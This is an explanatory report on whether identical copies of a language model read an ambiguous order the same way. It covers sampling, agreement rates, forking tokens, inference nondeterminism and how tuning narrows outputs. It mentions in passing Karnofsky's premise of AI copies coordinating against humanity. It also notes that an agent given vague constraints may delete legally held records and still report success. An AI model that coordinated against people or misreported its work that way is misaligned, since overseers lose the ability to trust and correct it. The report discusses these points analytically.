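# Do identical copies of an AI model read an ambiguous goal the same way?

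## The question, and the claim that depends on it

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time and can operate other software by writing commands. The company that owns a model can run thousands of copies of it at once, all with the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds to text. Companies now give these copies long tasks with little supervision, and the instructions are often vague. Several well-known forecasts about organizations staffed by AI depend on whether copies of one model would interpret a vague instruction the same way.

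Suppose a company gives a thousand copies of one model access to its customer database and the order "clean up the old customer records". One copy might delete the records of every customer who has bought nothing for some years. Another might keep all the records, but merge duplicates and correct misspelled addresses. A third might move inactive customers' records to cheap storage, from which staff could still retrieve them. Each copy has acted on a sensible reading of the order, meaning the aim it takes the words to state. These readings conflict, since no copy can correct or move a record that another has already deleted. An ambiguous goal is one that, like this order, fits two or more aims that call for different actions.

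### One set of weights, many outputs

Language models usually do not do the same thing on every run, although people expect that of a program. A model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it takes in its context, which is everything the copy has in front of it, including instructions, files, messages and its own earlier output. The weights turn that context into a probability for every token that could come next. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the context and repeats the step.

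A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. If a token has probability *p* at temperature 1, then at temperature *T* its probability is proportional to *p* raised to the power 1/*T*. In an invented example using the customer records, a copy has written "I will start by", and at temperature 1 the model gives "deleting" a probability of 50%, "merging" 30% and "archiving" 20%. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities become more uneven, at roughly 66%, 24% and 10%. At temperature 2 they become more even, at about 42%, 32% and 26%. At temperature zero the software takes the most likely token each time. The chosen word becomes part of the context for later tokens, so a copy that has written "deleting" will tend to go on and write a plan for deletion.

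Copies at work also rarely have the same context. One may have read a memo about storage costs before it reached the order, while another may have read a letter from a privacy lawyer. *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast of AI development published in April 2025, describes a safety team that uses this dependence on context. The team gives a model the same experiment twice, wiping its memory and changing the framing in between, and treats any difference in the results as suspect.

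Copies with identical weights therefore assign the same probabilities in the same context, so their outputs can differ but won't necessarily do so. If a model puts 99.9% of its probability on deletion, nearly every copy will delete, however the software samples. The agreement rate measures how consistently copies interpret a given order, as the probability that two independent runs arrive at the same reading.

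### What counts as a different reading

An order can be unclear because of its wording or because of what it leaves out. "Clean up" is ambiguous wording, because it can mean deleting, repairing or storing. The order also leaves out the age at which a record counts as old. *LHAW* (2026), a study of AI agents on long tasks, makes roughly the same distinction. A request with semantic ambiguity has several valid interpretations, each leading to a different answer that may still be complete. An underspecified request lacks information needed to complete the task. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) describes ambiguity as uncertainty about which problem the user means to pose, and underspecification as uncertainty about the facts of the case. It adds that competing readings can be found in the request itself, but nothing there shows that a fact is missing, so a model can assume a value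 and answer confidently.

The usage of "ambiguous" and "underspecified" is not settled. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) classes ambiguous words and references as one type of underspecification and missing components as another. Either type can lead copies to act differently, so the distinction matters less here. A thousand copies that all decide to delete will still do different things if some assume a cutoff of two years and others assume ten. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) examined how models fill such gaps, using 60 plausible requirements across three tasks. The researchers left some requirements out of the instructions and checked automatically whether the output met them anyway. Models could often guess the omitted requirements, but they did so inconsistently. This report therefore calls a goal ambiguous if unclear wording or missing detail leaves it open to two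 or more aims that call for different actions.

The effect of vagueness also depends on which part of the task is vague. *AM-Bench* (2026) compared agents' results on fully specified tasks with their results on versions in which the goal, the background information or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. Vague goals cut the share of completed tasks by 57.2 percentage points, partly because many agents stopped to ask for information. Vague constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73.0 points. Someone will notice when an agent fails to finish because its goal is unclear, but an agent with unclear constraints usually finishes, so its mistakes are easier to miss. In the customer database, such an agent can delete records under a legal hold and report success.

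Two copies can read a goal the same way and still work differently. They may differ in phrasing, when they merge the same duplicates but describe the work in different words, or in method, when one writes a script and the other goes through the entries one by one. A copy may also set out to merge duplicates and wipe a table by mistake, which leaves the database looking as if the copy had chosen deletion. The final state is therefore good evidence of a reading, but not proof. *LHAW* sorts its vague tasks partly by whether repeated trials end in different states, and it also looks at the agents' behavior. A copy that stops to ask which aim the manager had in mind has not yet adopted a reading.

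It can be hard to tell whether two copies read a goal differently or just chose different methods. For example, both might delete duplicate records, but only one makes a backup first. If the manager cares only about a tidy database, the copies differ only in method. But if the manager also wants to be able to undo the work, the copy that made no backup missed part of the goal. A usable test is whether the manager, seeing both results, would say the copies had tried to do different things.

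### The claim about coordination

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the most sweeping version of the claim in *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay developed with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. The essay concerns future systems that can do nearly anything a human can, and Patel is only 25% sure that it roughly describes how firms made of them would work. In his example, copies of an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replace all 30,000 middle managers, set the strategy for every product and review every proposed change to the code, with "everything flowing from a single coherent vision". The firm has no principal-agent problem among its staff, because every employee pursues the firm's ends and has the judgment to see what matters most. A central AI, "mega-Sundar", sends out specialized copies and reabsorbs what they learn. These models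 directly exchange their internal numerical representations instead of words, so there is "approximately no miscommunication, ever again".

Patel's specialized workers are distilled models, which developers train to imitate an existing model. They have their own weights, so they are not strictly copies. Experiments on instances with identical weights apply directly to the 30,000 managers but only indirectly to the specialists.

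The idea is older than today's language models. The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed it among the advantages of digital minds in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that AI Impacts reprints in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. He argues that human groups are inefficient because it is nearly impossible to give every member of a large group the same purpose. A "copy clan", which he defines as "a group of identical or almost identical programs sharing a common goal", would not have that problem.

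Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) had made a fuller argument about a different technology, software that reproduces the workings of a particular human brain. Shulman expects competition to favor superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. An owner could save one emulation with known loyalties and copy it billions of times to staff an army, a bureaucracy or a police force. After a short spell of work, a fresh copy from the same save would replace each member, before experience could change its values.

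Others hold weaker versions. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, imagines millions of instances of one powerful model that can work together "in the same way humans would collaborate". He doesn't claim that they would avoid the problems human teams have. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for a year. He starts from the premise that such systems coordinate against humanity and asks what would follow. In a footnote, he suggests that they could email each other, but he otherwise leaves aside how they would coordinate.

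### Four parts of the claim

Organizations lose effort to friction, which includes conflicting interests, misread orders, poor communication and duplicated work. Copies of an AI model would avoid it only if they shared the same aims, read orders the same way, communicated faithfully and divided work efficiently. Evidence that they do one of these things isn't necessarily evidence that they do the others.

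The sources argue most for the claim that copies share aims. Shulman argues that every copy starts with the motives and loyalties of the saved original, and that an owner can test those motives exhaustively before making more copies. Shulman also expects copies to diverge as their experiences differ, so the scheme depends on deleting them early. Bostrom defines a copy clan as having a common goal, and so argues for what follows from shared aims, not that copies have them. Patel infers shared aims from copying, but only among the staff. Patel expects the principal-agent problem between the AI executives and the human shareholders to get worse, because the executives would suddenly know everything while the shareholders would know no more than they do now.

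The claim also requires the copies to read an order the same way. All thousand copies in the customer database may want exactly what the manager wants and still disagree about whether that is deletion or repair. The economist Robin Hanson made the general point in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply to Shulman on the blog Overcoming Bias: "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". None of the people who make the claim argues for this part at any length. Bostrom's passage is about purposes and does not mention orders. Shulman has copies enforce regulations and even a liberal democratic constitution, which largely means applying general words to particular cases, and assumes that copies with the same motives would apply them alike. Patel comes closest, describing a single vision and staff who can judge what matters most, but does not discuss an order that good judges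 could read differently. Even an order to coordinate can be read in different ways. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) gives the example "agents should cooperate", which could mean that agents should share resources, keep out of each other's way or actively help one another.

Patel and Bostrom do give reasons to expect faithful communication. Bostrom imagines a billion copies that periodically synchronize their databases, so that each knows whatever any of them learned in the previous hour, provided they store memories in a standard format. Patel's argument relies on copies exchanging internal representations directly. According to *AI 2027*, a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 16.6 bits of information, while the internal state a model passes between its layers consists of thousands of numbers and could carry over 1,000 times as much. When the scenario came out, its authors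 knew of no leading company that had built such a channel into its best models, even for a single model's own reasoning. Copies that write to each other in ordinary language can misread a message just as they can misread an order. Patel also concedes in a footnote that future firms may want to keep communication in discrete tokens, because the narrow channel forces a sender to compress information into something useful.

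Even if copies could communicate directly, the manager would be outside that channel and would still write the order in words. In Patel's firm, the central AI could settle on one reading and pass it to everyone. Copies that receive the order separately have no step for agreeing on a reading unless someone builds one in.

Dividing work among copies is difficult, and their sameness may make it harder. If a thousand copies all decide to merge duplicates and all start with the customers whose names begin with A, they will get no more done than one copy would. Patel's answer is that copies can specialize and that organizing work costs less inside a firm of AIs. Amodei also mentions groups of copies trained further for particular tasks. *AI 2027* treats large-scale coordination as a skill that models lack at first. In its story, big organizations built from copies of an early model are not very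 effective, and the developer trains a successor on research problems that it must solve together with a thousand other copies. Later, 250,000 copies operate as a corporation with subdivisions and managers.

Hanson suggests that copies that adapt to different jobs may be hard to merge back into one mind that keeps all their adaptations, and that the single version that does best on average may be much worse at each job than the best specialist for it. An owner who keeps every copy identical would preserve the shared starting point that Shulman's argument depends on, but would give up some of the skill that makes dividing the work worthwhile.

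## How a spread of readings adds up across many copies

A thousand copies with identical aims can still interpret an order to clean up old customer records differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each copy has a 0.80 probability of taking it to mean deletion, 0.15 merging duplicates and 0.05 archiving. If every copy has the same context and samples independently, these probabilities determine how often two copies will agree and roughly how many of the thousand will differ from the majority.

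Two copies agree when both delete, both merge or both archive. The chance of each match is that reading's probability multiplied by itself, so the agreement rate is the sum of the squares:

0.80² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.64 + 0.0225 + 0.0025 = 0.665

Two copies agree 66.5% of the time, less than the 80% chance that any one of them will delete. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) defines agreement the same way and estimates the rate by counting matching pairs among repeated answers. If 50 runs produced 40 deletions, 8 merges and 2 archives, 809 of the 1,225 pairs would match, or 66.0%.

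Many researchers instead report semantic entropy, which *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) defines as a measure of spread over meanings. They group sampled answers that mean the same thing, add up the probabilities in each group to get *p*, and compute −Σ *p* log *p*. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 bits if all the answers mean the same thing, 1 bit for two equally likely meanings and 1.58 bits for three. The customer records example comes to 0.88 bits. Programs are easier to group than sentences because a computer can run them. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) puts two programs in the same group if they return the same outputs on a set of test inputs.

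Entropy is more sensitive to rare readings than the agreement rate is. A model that gives one reading 80% of its probability and twenty others 1% each has almost the same entropy as a model that splits its probability evenly among three, about 1.6 bits. But two copies of the first model agree 64% of the time, and two copies of the second only 33%. The agreement rate therefore measures more directly whether two copies will clash.

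### From two copies to a thousand

The probability that ten copies all choose deletion is 0.80¹⁰, or about 11%, and they will almost never all choose the same alternative. A thousand copies will practically never be unanimous. On average, 200 of them will choose something other than deletion, with about 150 merging duplicates and 50 archiving. That total will usually fall between 175 and 225.

Fewer copies differ when the most common reading is more probable, but even if its probability is 99%, about ten copies in a thousand will read the goal differently. The first row below uses the example above, and the other rows assume that all the copies that differ share one second reading.

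| Probability of the likeliest reading | Two copies agree | Ten copies are unanimous | Average dissenters in 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 66.5% | 11% | 200 |
| 90% | 82% | 35% | 100 |
| 99% | 98% | 90% | 10 |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 99% | 1 |

A thousand copies would have a 50% chance of all agreeing only if the most likely reading had a probability of about 99.93%. The effect of ten dissenters depends on how the company arranges the work. They mishandle 1% of the records if each copy has its own thousandth, but if every copy can reach the whole database, ten that delete can remove records that the other 990 meant to keep.

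### Many choices in one task

A long task usually raises more than one question of interpretation. After deciding to merge duplicates, for example, a copy still has to decide which version of an address to keep and whether two people at one address count as one customer. If two copies agree with probability 90% at each of 20 such choices, and the choices are independent, they agree on all of them with probability 0.90²⁰, or about 12%. They would need to agree with probability 96.6% at each choice to have an even chance of agreeing on all 20.

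Independence is a strong assumption here. It means that knowing whether a pair agrees on one choice doesn't help predict whether it agrees on the next. Without that assumption, and with 90% of pairs still agreeing on each choice, the share of pairs that agree on everything could be as high as 90%, if the same tenth of pairs disagreed every time, or as low as zero, if the disagreements were spread across as many pairs as possible.

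Studies of task success use the same multiplication, and their results fall both above and below its predictions. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on chains of dependent software tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single subtasks. If the steps were independent, it would complete a chain of 20 about 35% of the time, but it completed 72.7%. Grading probably explains part of the gap, since a long chain did not have to pass every intermediate check. It is also likely that a model that succeeds on the early parts of a chain tends to succeed on the later ones. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports a faster decline than independence predicts. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, which predicts 33.0% on tasks about four times as long, but it achieved only 22.2%. But this result doesn't hold for all ten models in the study. Their mean success fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, while the same rule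 applied to the mean predicts about 34%.

Early choices also constrain later ones. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original error typically entered 18% of the way through a run, and later steps reused the faulty plan or belief. A different reading of the goal could persist in the same way, since a copy that starts by deleting records has fewer duplicates left to merge. Two copies may then agree fully more than 12% of the time, but those that diverge early would do quite different work.

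### When copies are not independent

The calculations also assume that the copies do not influence each other and that they all have the same context. If their contexts differ, so do their probabilities. The chance that two copies agree, as defined in Ballestero and colleagues, is still found by multiplying their probabilities for each reading and adding the products. Suppose one copy has the original probabilities, while another has read a memo about keeping old records and now deletes with probability 0.10, merges with 0.30 and archives with 0.60. They agree 15.5% of the time, while two copies that had both read the memo would agree 46% of the time.

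Suppose instead that one copy interprets the order and writes a clear plan that all thousand copies follow. The reading is now chosen at random only once, so there is an 80% chance that all of them delete, a 15% chance that all merge and a 5% chance that all archive. If the manager wanted deletion, the average number of copies that get it wrong is still 200. With independent copies the actual number would almost certainly be close to 200, but with a shared plan there is an 80% chance that it is zero and a 20% chance that it is a thousand.

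Copies can also converge by seeing each other's choices. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) tested this with groups of copies choosing between two arbitrary options. One copy at a time saw everyone else's choice and updated its own. For most models, the probability of choosing the first option was close to ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1], where *m* is the first option's lead as a share of the group and β measures how strongly a copy follows the majority. At β = 0 each copy chooses at random, and when β is above 1 a lasting majority can form. In groups of 50, copies of GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did.

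For most models, β fell as groups grew, so the largest group likely to agree was about 30 copies for Llama 3 70B and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes this limit to the difficulty of seeing a slight majority in a long list of opinions. If so, a simple tally should help. But De Marzo and colleagues had found little difference between models on plain counting tasks, and linked the limit to the social setting described in the prompt.

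Copies can agree on the wrong reading. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) analyzed debate among copies that update their beliefs by counting one another's answers. They proved that in this idealized model, debate does not change the expected probability of a correct answer. A majority vote amplifies the most likely answer, which helps when that answer is correct. With five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, voting averaged 76.9% across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best form of debate. But in the manager example, a vote among a hundred copies would almost certainly choose deletion, even if the manager wanted the duplicates merged.

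### What matching samples can rule out

In practice, nobody knows the probabilities of the readings in advance, so researchers run the same prompt several times and compare the results. Suppose *k* independent runs all give the same reading. If the other readings have a combined probability of ε, the chance that *k* runs miss all of them is (1 − ε)ᵏ. Setting that equal to δ, the risk of error that the researcher will accept, gives

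*k* = log(δ) / log(1 − ε)

*Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025) derived this bound for disagreement between sampled programs. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) applied it to readings of a programming task.

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. Ten matching samples then rule out only a combined probability of other readings above about 26%, and 25 samples lower that limit to about 11%. Lowering it to 1% takes about 300 samples, and even then ten in a thousand copies could read the goal differently. When the number of samples *k* is large, the limit is about 3/*k*. Richter and Papadakis estimate that running a benchmark of 378 short programming tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs about $13 at ten samples per task and over $391 at 300.

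A small sample of readings can miss the correct one. Jia and colleagues describe a programming task with the instruction "swap cases of all letters, replace all vowels", which DeepSeek-V3 interpreted as intended in only 10% of samples. At that rate, ten samples would include no correct reading about 35% of the time.

The rate at which copies disagree sets a minimum for their error rate. Valentin and colleagues prove that the disagreement rate between programs is at most twice the error rate, because when two programs return different outputs for the same input, at least one is wrong. The same reasoning applies to an order with one intended reading. Copies that disagree 33.5% of the time, as in the example, must get it wrong at least 16.75% of the time, whichever reading the manager had in mind. Perfect agreement doesn't limit the error rate, because all the copies could be wrong in the same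 way.

### Averages over many prompts

The same average agreement rate can describe very different sets of orders. Suppose a company tests 100 orders and finds that two copies agree 82% of the time on average. The copies might split 90 to 10 on every order, or they might be unanimous on 64 orders and evenly divided between two readings on the other 36. With a thousand copies, the first case would produce about 100 dissenters on every order. The second would produce none on 64 orders and about 500 on each of the other 36, so the company would gain much more in the second case from finding and rewriting its worst orders.

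Richter and Papadakis found such a mix in code. Vague descriptions made programs less consistent on average, but on at least half the vague tasks in one benchmark, all ten samples behaved alike. Even prompts that look equally unanimous in a small sample can differ. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) notes that among prompts with no observed failures, some have higher underlying failure rates and are more likely to fail with more runs.

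An average over many prompts can also change with the number of runs differently from the result for any single prompt. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines how often a model solves a problem within a given number of attempts. On a single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as attempts are added. Over a whole benchmark, the average chance shrinks much more slowly if enough of the problems have very low success rates. Similarly, in the second company, the average chance of unanimity falls quickly at first as the number of copies grows, then stays at 64%, while the chance for each divided order keeps falling toward zero.

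### Matching and differing

Copies need to interpret an order the same way but choose different records to work on. Game theory treats these as separate games. In the matching game, two copies each score a point if they make the same choice, so each copy's expected score is their agreement rate. In the differing game, they each score a point if they make different choices, so the expected score is one minus that rate. Ballestero and colleagues show that two copies with the same input and no randomness get the best possible score in the matching game and the worst possible score in the differing game. Raising the temperature generally improves the differing score but lowers the matching score.

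Identical copies cannot reliably make different choices by choosing at random. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) considers copies that choose among several targets at the same moment, without communicating and with the same probabilities. They can match every time if each is certain to choose one particular target. They are most likely to differ if every target is equally likely, but two copies facing eight targets will still choose the same one at least one time in eight. If the two copies must take two new targets between them in each of four rounds, their chance of differing in every round is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27%. Ten copies choosing evenly among ten jobs would all pick different ones only about once in 2,800 attempts.

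*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) told copies that their partners were running the same model. It found that identical reasoning tended to help in games that rewarded matching and hurt in games that rewarded differing. Models also often fail to randomize when they should. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested a game in which two copies in the same role should agree only half the time. When they reasoned without a random number generator, most models' copies agreed at least 83% of the time.

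Copies can do well at both the matching game and the differing game if their contexts differ where their choices need to differ. Yuan and colleagues show that reliable matching requires identical probabilities, while reliable differing requires that no two copies assign probability to the same target. Labeling one copy "Leader" and the other "Follower" did not prevent collisions at temperature zero, because the labels did not specify which targets belonged to which copy. For the customer database, a manager could give every copy the same definition of "clean up" but a different block of customer numbers.

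## Why one set of weights gives several readings, and what narrows them

In the customer records example, a run has an 80% chance of ending in deletion, a 15% chance of ending in merging and a 5% chance of ending in archiving. A copy arrives at its reading through the words it happens to write along the way; the software never picks a reading directly using those odds.

### How two copies come apart

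Suppose a copy starts by restating the order. It calls the records "outdated" with probability 80% and "inaccurate" with probability 20%. After "outdated" it deletes them 95% of the time, and after "inaccurate" only 20% of the time. The overall chance of deletion is still 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.80. But once the copy has written the word, and before it touches any record, its chance of deleting is either 95% or 20%. Two copies that wrote different words will make the same choice at most 23% of the time.

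*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) proposed that single words of this kind, which it called forking tokens, can lead a text to a very different outcome. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, mapped them in two small models answering 100 multiple-choice questions. At every token of each answer, or every sentence for the model that reasons at length, they generated 200 continuations for each plausible next token and recorded the final answers. The odds of each final answer mostly stayed flat or drifted slowly, then jumped at a few points, sometimes after a single token. Most of the words a copy writes therefore make little difference to the outcome.

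When a model is unsure which word to write, the alternatives don't always lead to different readings. A copy that wavers between "delete" and "remove", for example, has only one reading. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) found that methods that look for uncertain tokens often pick out choices between near-equivalents, such as "company" and "company's". A better test is to continue the text from each alternative and check whether the endings differ.

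Copies can also diverge before their text shows it. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) found that the odds of a model's final answer settled before the answer appeared in the text, even when the answer was wrong. By the time a copy writes that it will delete the records, the prompt or its own earlier words may have already determined that choice.

Once an answer is in the context, it influences later ones. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured this in 22 models. Each model received a yes/no question, such as whether chess is a sport. Armstrong inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's own reply, then asked a different question about chess. The two versions of the conversation differed only in that one token, so nothing else could explain a change in the second answer. The inserted answer shifted the second one, although nobody had asked the model to be consistent.

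But the shift did not always favor consistency. For some pairs of questions, a first "Yes" made a second "Yes" less likely. In one model, changing only the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of the context) reversed how the model's internal circuit responded to the earlier answer. Writing down a reading will usually make a copy more likely to keep it, because the later text has to fit with it, but these results don't guarantee that the copy will.

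A reading that a copy has given up can still affect how it reads later text. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) studied garden-path sentences, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". A reader first takes the deer to be what the man hunted, then has to revise at "ran". After such a sentence, models were more likely to make the same kind of first guess in the next one. The effect was about three quarters as strong as after a sentence in which the noun was the verb's object. Correcting a copy halfway through a job probably does not put it in the same state as a copy that never misread the order, because the mistaken plan is still in its context.

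### Differences at temperature zero

Copies with the same context should write the same text at temperature zero, but they often don't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by Horace He, traces the problem to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

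A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the service is. The batch size affects the order in which the server adds numbers, so the same request can produce slightly different scores for the candidate tokens at different times. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks.

The company tested this by giving Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses shared the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City". The company then replaced the calculations with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 responses were identical.

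Two of the original texts would match word for word less than 8% of the time. But the first divergence did not change the meaning, because Queens is part of New York City. The test compared wording and did not measure how often rounding changes a reading. For that to happen, two possible tokens would have to be nearly tied at a point where the choice affects the reading.

Repeatable software runs somewhat more slowly. In the company's test, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two repeatable versions, neither heavily optimized. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) builds on this work and describes a repeatable mode for SGLang, a program for running models.

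Copies that all write the same text may still not adopt the likeliest reading. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) distinguishes taking the likeliest token at each step from finding the likeliest whole text, which is much harder to compute. Similarly, the likeliest token can differ from the likeliest reading when several tokens express the same reading. Suppose a plan for handling duplicates begins with "delete" 40% of the time, "merge" 30% and "combine" 30%. Copies that sample at temperature 1 will usually merge the duplicates, but at temperature zero every copy will delete them.

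### Differences in context

Repeatable arithmetic does not help when copies have different files, different roles or the same messages in a different order. Order matters because the first question a copy answers becomes part of the context for the next, as Armstrong's experiment illustrates.

A model can be almost certain in each context and still change its answer between contexts. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answer opinion surveys as people with specified traits such as age, income and party. For 57% of the person-question pairs they repeated, all 50 calls gave the same answer. When they shuffled the answer options and reworded the questions from call to call, the answers varied more, and their distance from the results of a real survey fell by 21%.

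Repeated runs of one prompt can therefore overstate how well copies with different files would agree.

### Base models and tuned models

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, which produces a base model. They then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. This second stage, called instruction tuning, strongly affects how many readings of an ambiguous goal remain.

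*Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of model on Chinese sentences with more than one meaning. Each model translated each sentence into English 50 times, because a translation can usually express only one meaning. One phrase can mean "the cat that protects its owner" or "protect the owner's cat". Another can mean "a fully sealed package" or "all the sealed packages". Each cell below gives the percentage of translations with the first meaning, then the second. The rest had other meanings or were poor.

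| Model | Cat, base | Cat, tuned | Package, base | Package, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 36 / 46 | 100 / 0 | 62 / 26 | 100 / 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 / 86 | 0 / 100 | 24 / 70 | 96 / 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40 / 42 | 100 / 0 | 18 / 60 | 0 / 76 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4 / 86 | 0 / 100 | 52 / 38 | 100 / 0 |

Two copies of the base Qwen3-8B would agree on the cat phrase a little over a third of the time. All 50 samples from the tuned version gave the same reading, though other readings could still have a combined probability of up to about 6%. Across the whole set of sentences, average semantic entropy was 69% to 77% lower in the tuned model than in the base model for all five pairs compared.

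The preferred reading depended on the model as well as the sentence. The tuned Qwen3-8B always chose the cat that protects its owner, while the tuned Qwen3-14B always chose protecting the owner's cat. Tuned models also sometimes preferred a different reading from their base models. The base Qwen3-14B preferred "all the sealed packages" by 70% to 24%, but its tuned version chose the other meaning 96% of the time. The two versions received slightly different prompts, which may explain part of the change.

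Some ambiguous sentences produce little variation even in a base model. A third sentence could mean that someone protects the weak or that the weak do the protecting. All four base models gave the first meaning in at least 92% of translations and never gave the second. Mo and colleagues attribute this to everyday usage, since people talk about protecting the weak far more often than about the weak protecting others. If one meaning of an order is overwhelmingly common, few copies may therefore read it differently, even when the grammar allows another meaning.

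### Why a wide spread is hard to learn

Ambiguity explains only part of the variety in a base model's output. The base Qwen3-8B had an average semantic entropy of 1.32 on ambiguous sentences and 1.07 on similar sentences with a single meaning.

*Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) gives one reason to distrust such a spread. The more next tokens are plausible in a context, the harder it is for a network to learn their probabilities accurately. "Ambiguity" in the paper refers to the number of plausible next tokens, not the number of readings a goal has.

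They show this mathematically for a simplified model in which *k* next tokens are equally likely. A network of a given size can store only about 1/*k* as many such contexts as contexts with a single possible continuation. To represent every such set of probabilities exactly, the network needs at least 2*k* numbers to represent the context just before its final step. Each correct token appears in only one example in *k*, so early learning is about *k* times slower. Every training example shows just one of the *k* tokens, so the examples pull the network in different directions and leave an error that further training at the same settings does not remove.

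The researchers then trained small networks on word sequences whose true probabilities they knew. Among contexts equally common in the training data, the networks predicted less accurately when more next words were plausible. The networks erred by giving some probability to words that should have had none. The researchers found the same loss of accuracy when they compared two real base models, using the larger model's predictions in place of the unknown true probabilities.

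The curse therefore does not narrow a model's readings, and in these tests it widened the spread. It also makes a base model's 36 to 46 split an unreliable guide to how often people intend each meaning. The effect should be mild where the next word separates two clear readings, and stronger where there are dozens of possible next steps.

### Why tuning favors one answer

Jang and colleagues looked for when in training the narrowing occurs. They asked models to choose among options with stated odds, such as 70% and 30%, and measured how far the choices fell from those odds on a scale from 0 to 1. For OLMo-2, whose developers have released the model from every stage of training, the distance was 0.24 in the base model. It rose to 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on human preferences and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

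More training of the original kind did not have this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions of extra tokens, mostly code, was 0.17 away from the stated odds, compared with 0.20 for its base model and 0.54 for the instruction-tuned version. This distance alone does not prove narrowing, because a model can also miss the stated odds by spreading its choices too widely. But when the researchers gradually added the weight changes from tuning to the base models, the probability of the most likely answer rose, from 0.59 to 0.95 in Qwen2.5.

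*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the narrowing to the people who judge answers. In preference training, developers derive a score from human ratings and adjust the model to produce answers that score well. The paper's hypothesis, typicality bias, is that people rate familiar-sounding text higher even when it is no better. The researchers tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to give higher helpfulness ratings to the answer that was more probable under a base model.

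A small bias of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose the score of an answer is its real usefulness plus α times the logarithm of its probability in the base model. Preference training maximizes the score minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. If several answers are equally useful, the best solution gives each a probability proportional to

*p*^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

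and *p* is its probability in the base model. This is the formula for lowering the temperature to 1/γ. If deletion, merging and archiving are equally useful and start at 50%, 30% and 20%, then with γ = 5 they end at about 92%, 7% and 1%. The agreement rate rises from 38% to 85%.

Typicality bias is one cause of narrowing among several. The formula predicts that the base model's favorite wins every tie, so it cannot explain why the tuned Qwen3-14B switched to the other meaning of the package phrase. Narrowing also does not require human preferences, since Jang and colleagues found it in a Mistral model whose developer describes tuning on example answers only. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), tuning on examples can leave outputs less or more varied than the examples, depending on the model and the data.

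Raising the temperature may not restore the lost readings. On some of Jang and colleagues' requests, GPT-4o favored one option so heavily that a 70/30 split would have required a temperature near 17, and the highest available setting was 2. But when they asked for the probabilities in a single reply, instead of one choice per call, the average distance from the target fell from 0.52 to 0.03. Tuning had changed what the model chose without removing its knowledge of the alternatives. A copy that would always delete the customer records may still be able to list merging and archiving if the manager asks what the order could mean.

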